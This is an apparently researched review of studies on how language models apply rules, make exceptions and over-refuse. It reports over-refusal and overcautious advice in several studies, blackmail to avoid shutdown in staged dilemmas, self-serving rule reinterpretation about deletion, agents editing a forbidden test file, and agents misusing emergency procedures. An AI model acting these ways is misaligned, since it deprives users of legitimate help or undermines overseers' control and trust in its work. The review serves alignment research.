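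Telling a model to watch for exceptions can make it apply exceptions that don't hold. When the researchers then told Claude to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but it now wrongly accepted 20 people, and its accuracy dropped to 65%.

By April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right with the original prompt, though its model name hadn't changed, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. Simpson and colleagues, who work for Aethis, a company with a competing system, argue that such unannounced changes make language models risky for legal decisions. Their results also show that strong models of early 2026 could already handle most nested exceptions.

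There is little evidence on reasoning about statutes. On 20 harder cases about construction insurance, GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning, and all 20 at a setting where it reasoned about every case. The difference of one case could easily be chance, so we can say only that reasoning did no visible harm. An earlier version of the paper claimed that GPT-5.4 did worse at the reasoning setting, with 7 of 11 cases right, but the researchers withdrew the claim when a repeat gave 11 of 11.

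Older models had more trouble with such rules. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes SARA, a widely used test with 376 cases about nine edited sections of the US tax code. According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), researchers found in 2023 that GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors on SARA, and especially on invented statutes. *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found in a small test that GPT-4o's explanations went wrong when rules conflicted, and that stating which rule had priority helped only somewhat.

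None of these legal studies trained a model on rationales. Statutes would suit that training better than irregular verbs, because a good legal rationale goes through each exemption, including those that don't apply. For example, the rationale "She is 25, so the age exemption doesn't cover her, but she has 1,500 hours, so she needs no license" shows how the conditions fit together. In Altabaa and colleagues' theory, rationales help most when they show the check for exceptions even in ordinary cases. Rationales would help less with unwritten exceptions, such as those a sensible official might make to a policy.

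## When a model should make an exception to a policy

Unlike most statutes, everyday policies often don't list their exceptions, so the person applying one may have to decide whether to set it aside. For example, a museum attendant might let a parent in after closing to collect a child. Such cases have no written answer, so researchers usually compare a model's decisions with what most people would do.

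*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used 148 short stories about three rules: waiting in line, leaving other people's property alone, and not cannonballing into a summer camp's pool. A majority of people favored breaking the rule in 58 of the stories. For example, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar skip the line, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip it.

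OpenAI's InstructGPT almost always kept to the rule. It agreed with the majority 64% of the time, barely more than the 61% it would have scored by always forbidding the exception. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. The researchers then prompted it to consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before answering.

Guided reasoning raised overall accuracy only to 66%, but it changed which mistakes the model made. The published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 10% to 42% on the exceptions and fell from 99% to 82% on the other stories, so the exception gap shrank from about 89 points to 40. The model rightly allowed roughly 18 more exceptions, but it also wrongly allowed about 16 more.

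### A ten-dollar limit on flour

That experiment involved no training. In the April 2026 version of *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral also trained models on people's decisions and reasons. They wrote ten scenarios, each with one policy and six versions of a request that breaks it to different degrees. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the version.

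The researchers showed 303 people in the United States one version of each scenario and asked them to answer yes or no and give a reason. About 50 people judged each version. The researchers also gave the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, while the models mostly refused. People also took the size of the violation into account. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 59.6% accepted an order from 10.01 miles away, but only 9.4% accepted one from 25 miles away. Models often refused both. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48. OpenAI's group included two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini.

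The main measure is the distance between a model's refusal rate and people's, averaged over the versions. For the $10.01 flour, 7.7% of people refused, so a model that always refuses is 92.3 percentage points away.

A chain of thought didn't make GPT-4o-mini stricter, but it reduced the model's average distance from people only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of versions on which the model differed significantly from people fell from 60 to 51. That may partly be because the researchers collected only ten chain-of-thought answers per version, compared with 1,000 direct answers, and smaller samples make differences harder to detect.

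Reasoning can also produce new arguments for the same refusal. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it replied that the friend might be upset about the budget, and when they told it to think about virtues, it cited trustworthiness.

The questions allowed only yes or no, which may make the models look stricter than they are. A sensible shopper might text the friend, and GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price. Each prompt also gave only one policy, and models may apply a policy more strictly on its own than in a handbook. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models judge a rule violated less often when they see it within a full set of rules.

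### Labels compared with explanations

For each scenario, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers. They trained some copies on only a "Yes" or "No" and others on a "Yes" or "No" followed by the person's reason, about 18 words in all.

| Model and training | Examples per scenario | Scenarios tested | Average distance from people | Versions significantly different from people |
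|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | None | 10 | 42.6 points | 29 of 30 (in the five scenarios used for explanations) |
| GPT-4o, labels | 303 | 4 | 29.3 | 23 of 24 |
| GPT-4o, explanations | 50 | 5 | 15.9 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | None | 10 | 37.4 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels | 303 | 10 | 16.2 | 20 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 303 | 10 | 21.9 | 32 of 60 |

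The paper's abstract describes explanations as critical for aligning models with people. That fits the results for GPT-4o, but Gemini did better with labels alone.

The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's training service rejected many of the datasets. The two kinds of training therefore covered different scenarios, and only the explanation-trained models included one for flour. This mismatch can't account for the result. Even if the flour model had matched people perfectly, the explanation-trained models would have averaged 19.9 points on the other four scenarios (5 × 15.9 ÷ 4), still well below the label-trained models' 29.3. The label-trained models also had six times as many examples, which should have helped them. But a fairer test would train GPT-4o on the same 50 answers with and without the reasons.

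The Gemini comparison is fairer because both kinds of training used 303 answers to each of the ten scenarios. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of labels can make up for missing explanations. But GPT-4o also had 303 labels per scenario, and its answers were still 29.3 points from people's, so the number of labels can't explain why the two models differed. The cause is probably a difference between the models themselves or in how the two companies' services train them.

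Gemini may have done worse with explanations than with labels because the explanations diluted its training on the answers, which made up only about one word in 18. But GPT-4o's training would have had the same problem, so dilution can't explain why explanations helped GPT-4o more than labels did and helped Gemini less.

All of these tests used questions from the training data, and the human refusal rates included the answers that the models had trained on. The tests therefore measure how well a model reproduces judgments it was trained on. Tests on scenarios outside the training data are better evidence of whether it has learned when to make an exception.

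### Better judgment or just fewer refusals

The researchers also tested each explanation-trained model on the nine scenarios it hadn't been trained on. The GPT-4o models were 23.6 points from people on average, compared with 42.6 for the untrained model. The Gemini models were 15.8 points away, compared with 37.4. A model trained on one situation, such as returning a damaged shirt, therefore tended to become more like people in unrelated ones.

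This is the strongest result in the paper, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused it. The researchers write that Gemini models trained on labels also transferred to new scenarios, but they give distances only for models trained with explanations.

Oddly, the Gemini models came closer to people on new scenarios (15.8 points away) than on the ones they had trained on (21.9). Averaging may explain this. If people refuse half the time, and one model refuses 30% of the time and another 70%, each is 20 points away, but their average matches people exactly. The researchers averaged refusal rates across models in a related check, and if they did so here too, opposite errors would have canceled out.

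A model can also get closer to people's refusal rates simply by refusing less. Suppose those rates were spread evenly between 8% and 91%. A model that refused half the time, regardless of circumstances, would differ from people by about 21 percentage points on average. Some of the trained models came about that close, so the average distance alone can't distinguish good judgment from indiscriminate leniency.

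In an appendix, the researchers addressed this by pairing the models' refusal rates at the six severity levels with people's rates in every possible order. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the true order gave a closer match than any shuffled one. The trained models' refusals therefore varied with severity much as people's did. The check doesn't show how much of the improvement came from refusing less overall, or whether the untrained models already had some of the same pattern.

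Separate scores for exceptions and other cases would help show whether training had only made the model lenient. If it had, the model would agree with the majority more often on versions where most people make an exception and less often on the rest.

### Why these explanations may make a model more flexible

In the vehicle task, people explained why an item might belong to a category, but there was no reason behind the exceptions. In the policy scenarios, people who made an exception explained why the rule shouldn't apply. One person wrote about the torn shirt, "They received damaged goods". After training, GPT-4o justified buying the flour with "It's only a penny more".

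These reasons are also broad patterns. "A tiny overrun doesn't matter" applies to a pizza order from 10.01 miles away as well as to flour for $10.01. So even if explanations push a model toward general patterns, the pattern here may support making an exception. Similarly, people who explained the robots did better because a broader rule covered the apparent exceptions.

If this is right, the model may overgeneralize the *exception*. Paying an extra cent for flour is harmless, but being "only slightly over" is a bad reason to exceed the maximum dose of a drug. The ten scenarios test this mistake poorly because the researchers designed them so that people would refuse less as the violation became milder. A better test would add small violations that nearly everyone would refuse to allow.

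The people who refused also gave reasons, which could help show whether the content of an explanation matters. A researcher could train one model only on refusals with reasons and another on the same refusals without them. If explanations of any kind improve judgment, the first model should handle exceptions better than the second. If the content of the explanations matters most, the first model may become even stricter.

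### Too strict in one test and too lax in another

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of labels and explanations on a model released in 2026. Other tests show that how newer models treat rules depends heavily on the situation.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on made-up requests for help getting around a rule. When the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason to break it, the models gave usable help only 22.7% of the time. They helped with 4.2% of control requests, in which the rule deserved to be followed, so the reasons for an exception had some effect on their responses.

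Some of this caution was reasonable, because over half of the requests with a good reason to break the rule called for information that could be dangerous in itself. But the models also failed to help with 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such information, counting all the good reasons to break a rule, including that the rule was unjust. Extended reasoning made no visible difference to GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of requests with thinking on and 9.9% with it off. More than half of the responses that didn't help had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, although the model that scored them tended to overcount such discussion. Grok 4 helped with far more of the requests that had a good reason to break the rule (58.0%), but it also helped with 33.5% of the control requests.

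Models can also be too willing to break rules. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models act as office agents on tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the researchers told the agents to see the task through and sent them back to work whenever they stopped, the agents broke rules found in internal documents in 43.6% of runs. They broke the same rules in only 8.5% of runs when the user had stated them. For the rules in documents, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

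Many of these violations were unjustified exceptions. In 52 of 178 sampled violations by agents that had stopped short without the added pressure, the agent used an exception procedure, such as an emergency option, after the normal procedure was blocked. None of the tasks met the conditions for using it. One agent noted that an option was meant for payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway.

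In the flour experiment, the policy was in the prompt, much like the rules that users stated to these agents. How strictly a model followed that policy may therefore not reliably predict how it treats a rule it finds in a company handbook.

### The case for and against strict compliance

The flour experiment treats ordinary people's judgment as the standard, but those people weren't responsible for the pizza chain or the university whose policies they set aside. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow a policy more closely, and that people in other countries might judge differently. But professionals may still be less strict than models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT followed the law at least as often as human judges in every condition of an experiment on legal decisions. *Judge AI* (2026), which also compares GPT with judges, cautions that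 we may be unable to know whether GPT or the judges decided better.

The main argument against strict compliance is that nobody can foresee every case when writing a policy. A family that earns one dollar too much for immediate food stamps could wait up to 45 days, and 79.1% of people in the flour experiment would have given the family the benefits at once. Refusing to do so does little to serve the purpose of an income limit.

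*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, says that clear rules make behavior more predictable, violations easier to spot and manipulation harder. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but prefers rules where errors would do serious harm, judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

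Customers may try to manipulate a customer service model into making exceptions. One of the ten scenarios involves a passenger with a nonchangeable ticket who wants to fly home early to say goodbye to a father entering hospice. Many people would want an airline agent to help. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a violation when an agent gives in to an emotional appeal and makes an unauthorized exception. The same decision could therefore count as good judgment on one test and a failure on another. An airline also can't easily check every such story, and customers would soon learn which ones work.

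Flexible decisions can be unfair as well. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5, handle product returns under a retail policy open to several interpretations. The models often reached different decisions on the same case. Extraverted and neurotic customers, played by another model, got better outcomes than agreeable ones. A strict rule would at least treat customers the same regardless of personality.

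The reasoning behind a justified exception can also excuse an unjustified one. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had instructions not to edit a test file. DeepSeek V4 Pro edited it after reasoning that the instruction might be meant for "the normal case". Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant trials, but none did after the researchers added a sentence that made the priority clear. This suggests developers can sometimes prevent bad exceptions by writing clearer instructions.

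Training on rule-breaking carries a related risk. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning three models on norm-breaking behavior shifted their stated reasons toward self-interest. Cheating differs from paying an extra cent for flour, but the result is a reason to check what else changes when a model learns to make exceptions.

Whether it is worth considering an exception also depends on the cost of doing so. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should aim for decisions that the people affected would agree to, and treat rules as a cheap approximation of such agreements. In simplified form, the system should choose the method *m* that maximizes

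$$E[B(m) - C(m)]$$

where *B* is the benefit of the resulting decision to the people affected and *C* is the cost of reaching it. Suppose a policy gives the wrong result in one case in a hundred, each mistake costs $5, and checking a case properly costs 10 cents. Following the policy without checking loses 5 cents per case on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If each mistake costs $50, the average loss is 50 cents, and checking every case is cheaper.

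An agent can also refer a difficult case to someone with more authority. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) describes how a legal aid service in New South Wales, Australia, handles applicants whose income is too high. The lawyer assigned to the case can ask for an exception, and another staff member reviews the request and usually approves it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI agents often can't consult a supervisor in this way. An agent that can't must either refuse a reasonable request or make an exception that nobody has authorized.

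## Teaching models the reasons behind their values and refusals

Developers who teach a model the reasons behind its values usually want it to generalize broadly, because they can't write an example for every situation it will meet. The same tendency that helps the model behave well in a new situation can also lead it to apply a principle where it should make an exception, which makes overgeneralization harder to spot.

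### Anthropic's experiments with explained behavior

In 2025 Anthropic published staged tests in which AI agents from several companies sometimes seriously misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. Its main measure was the average rate of misbehavior across three staged dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

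The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then added instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world, generated new transcripts, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

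"Reasoning" here means the explanation the AI gives the user, not hidden thinking before the answer, which the researchers had turned off in all these datasets. The experiment therefore tests training on written explanations, like the fine-tuning on people's reasons for policy exceptions.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, though. The most effective instructions also told the model to oppose deception, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the responses could differ in attitude as well as in how much they explain. A cleaner test would delete the explanations from the best transcripts and train another copy of the model on what remained.

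A much smaller dataset contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In the tests, the AI itself faced the dilemma and had tools it could misuse. Training on the advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same as training on about 85 million tokens built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated check for misbehavior. These results are good evidence of broad generalization, because the advice was so unlike the tests.

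To make the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution. Training on the responses without this rewriting left the misconduct rate at 19%, barely lower than before training. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either.

### Whether the lessons reached too far

Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether the trained models became too cautious. They score the staged dilemmas only on harmful actions, so a model that did nothing would get a perfect score. Their list of limitations includes situations in which Claude might still do harm, but doesn't mention that it might wrongly hold back.

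They evidently knew about the problem, because they warn in their instructions for rewriting training documents that refusing to take part in an ambiguous situation is often worse. However, Claude is very cautious in the one advice transcript they print, which was chosen at random. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the architect suggests 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number, saying the decision should involve the operations teams, the leadership and perhaps regulators. It then suggests different levels of approval for different risks.

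That advice is sensible for a power grid, but it would be unhelpful to someone asking how much notice to give before a book club meeting. A researcher could test for this by asking the model for many such low-stakes judgments before and after training and counting how often it declines.

Anthropic also developed the method, ran the tests on its own models and used its own constitution as the standard. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results.

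Another developer, Google DeepMind, did run into overgeneralization. In 2026, its researchers Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda used similar methods to teach good traits to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on examples in which it asked users to clarify unclear questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

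The team's explanation is that a dataset full of "if X, then do Y" examples teaches a model to always do Y, because that is enough to lower the loss. In this case the cause seems to have been the choice of examples, not any reasons attached to them. Adding clear questions with plain answers would have shown the model when not to ask. The team's most effective description of traits also covered how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team didn't test whether that part made the description more effective.

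### Teaching the reasons before the examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught a model the reasons for its intended values separately from examples of the behavior they wanted. They first trained it on synthetic documents, such as memos and blog posts, that discussed those values and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned it on the examples. The first stage is called midtraining because it comes between the original training and fine-tuning.

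In an experiment illustrating the method, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B learned the same preferences from the same examples, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The explanation determined how the model generalized, as it did for the artificial agents that learned to choose objects by color, shape or texture. If the goal were only to teach preferences about cheese, the change in political positions would be a serious overgeneralization.

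The main experiment used staged dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent learns it may be replaced. One comparison method came from the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning about its written rules.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
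| Reasons first, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Teaching the reasons first did much better here, though training on written reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B when given far more examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* also notes that the study covered only one kind of misconduct and didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways to write the same five rules: on their own, with explanations of their purpose, and with more detailed subrules. The last two were equally long. Both reduced misconduct and made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse harmful behavior. For example, The Decoder reports that a model might classify its own deletion as one of the irreversible actions a rule exists to prevent.

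That argument applies a rule to a case it was never meant for, so it is a self-serving form of overgeneralization. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose can therefore narrow how a model applies it, probably because the purpose helps the model recognize cases that the rule doesn't cover.

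This supports Anthropic's argument for giving Claude reasons. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails. The current one favors judgment, on the grounds that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when the rule doesn't fit. In it, Anthropic also warns that a rigid rule may generalize badly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. Anthropic thus expects unexplained rules to cause the kind of harm that psychologists found when people explained unreliable patterns.

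### How firmly the reasons hold

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the two-stage method independently. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

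The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model trained on this version followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues present this as a weakness of midtraining, but it also bears on how models handle exceptions. In the new data, the charter had exceptions in 2% of cases, while "pick the cheapest" had none. The model mostly switched to the rule that fitted every example rather than keeping the charter and memorizing 164 exceptions, much as people who explained the robots tended to find the rule that fitted all eight. A model can therefore quickly drop a rule it learned from thousands of documents when another rule fits the data better.

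Teaching the reasons also helped less than one might hope with rules that the examples left out. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. After training on the documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time instead of 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 37% of the time instead of 26%. Compliance rose less when the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated those two clauses with ones that only described them.

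OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar weakness. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. In these experiments, generalizing too little was a bigger problem than generalizing too much.

### A balloon and a house

Refusals are a more direct test because researchers can count how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses the exceptions, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

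*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "How do I blow up a balloon?" A model that has learned to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may have learned to treat "blow up" as a sign of danger. One of the paper's models refused the balloon question, saying it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm.

The wording of the training explanation could make this mistake more or less likely. "Such a request could cause serious harm" doesn't identify what is wrong with the request, so a model could associate the harm with the words "blow up". "Blowing up a house can kill people and destroy property" ties the danger to the house and doesn't apply to a balloon. As with the robots, the apparent exceptions fit a better rule, which is to judge a request by what the person wants to do rather than by the words they use.

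Kim and Kim trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful ones. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, ran a similar experiment on 15 models with 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The table shows results for three of the models on two tests that both studies used.

| Model | Training response to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
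|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (Si and colleagues) | Refusal only | 1% | 64% |
| | Reason, then refusal | 1% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Kim and Kim) | Refusal only | 2% | 48% |
| | Refusal, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| | Reason, then refusal | 4% | 60% |
| | Reason only | 6% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B (Kim and Kim) | Refusal only | 1% | 56% |
| | Refusal, then reason | 0% | 49% |
| | Reason, then refusal | 2% | 60% |
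| | Reason only | 6% | 75% |

All three models answered more harmless requests after training on refusals preceded by a reason than after training on refusals alone. Llama-2-70B, trained on reasons written by GPT-4, improved by a large amount without becoming less safe. Si and colleagues found that reasons a model had written for itself also helped, but less.

Adding a reason *after* the refusal had the opposite effect. The models answered 7–9 points fewer harmless requests than with bare refusals, and they did not answer more harmful ones. We would expect this result if explanations made models overgeneralize, and putting the answer first is the cleaner test of training on explanations. But the evidence is weak, because on a second set of harmless requests the rate fell only 3 points for Llama and rose 2 points for Mistral.

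Much of the benefit of putting the reason first may therefore come from the text the model writes before it decides. Si and colleagues also found an improvement without any training when they asked Gemma-7B's chat version to reason first. It answered 68% of the harmless look-alikes instead of 52%, and harmful answers stayed at 1–2%.

Stock phrases also contributed to over-refusal. When Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each response that contained only a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered 44% of the harmless look-alikes instead of 71%. This was almost as few as when the responses began with a refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of look-alikes answered from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening seems to teach the model to sort requests by their surface features before it has written anything about their content.

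The content of the reasons also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the harmless look-alikes when the reasons named the dangerous act, compared with 66% when they referred only to "such a request". The specific reasons also raised harmful answers from 2% to 5%.

### Safety training for reasoning models

The best-known attempt to teach a model to reason about its safety rules is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024. OpenAI gave a model the written safety policy, had it reason about requests using the policy, and then trained on that reasoning with the policy removed from the prompt. Si and colleagues say the resulting model was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and refused harmless requests less often.

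Later methods have often increased over-refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested six kinds of safety training on four reasoning models. Some trained the model on written safety reasoning, and others rewarded good reasoning. The harmful requests came from especially difficult tests. The table gives the results for two of the models, with over-refusal converted into the share of harmless requests answered.

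| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 94.0% | 26.5% | 55.1% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 54.5% | 71.7% | 85.2% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 62.2% | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 55.4% | 18.8% | 47.7% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 65.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
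| STAIR | 53.8% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 31.4% |

Across the four models, over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and method, and none of the 24 improved on both kinds of request. After STAIR, Qwen3-8B answered harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, so the training made it refuse more without making it better at telling them apart. With RAPO, the rates were 30 points apart, compared with 7 before the training, so some methods did teach models to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

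These results can be reconciled with Si and colleagues' because the two studies made different comparisons. Si and colleagues compared training on reasons with training on bare refusals, while Ri and colleagues compared it with no added safety training. Training on bare refusals can make a model refuse too much. After such training, Llama-2-70B failed to answer 36% of the harmless look-alikes. Adding reasons can therefore reduce the over-refusal that safety training causes without eliminating it. The remaining increase can be large. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that STAR-1 raised another model's over-refusal rate from 1.6% to 36.4%.

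Ri and colleagues also found evidence that models often lean toward a decision before they write any reasoning. A simple classifier could predict with 76–88% accuracy whether a model would refuse, based on its internal state at the first token of its thinking. Once a fifth of the thinking was complete, different continuations rarely led to different decisions. If the written reasoning mostly follows a decision the model has already begun to make, training it to write more about safety may not help it recognize a harmless request.

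The choice of training requests may also matter. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to restate the request, say in a sentence why it is or isn't harmful, and then refuse or answer. The dataset had about 900 harmful requests and only 100 harmless ones, so a model could do well in training by refusing nearly everything. That strategy would do worse if a larger share of the requests were harmless but resembled harmful ones.

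Other researchers have had some success by training for the exceptions directly. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a dataset of written reasoning designed to reduce over-refusal. Adding it to reasoning models' training made them much safer, and they still answered nearly all the harmless requests. *AdvChain* (2025) reports less over-refusal after training on reasoning that starts out too hesitant and then corrects itself. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded a small model for exploring harmful lines of thought and still ending with a safe answer. This reduced over-refusal on ambiguous requests without making the model less safe.
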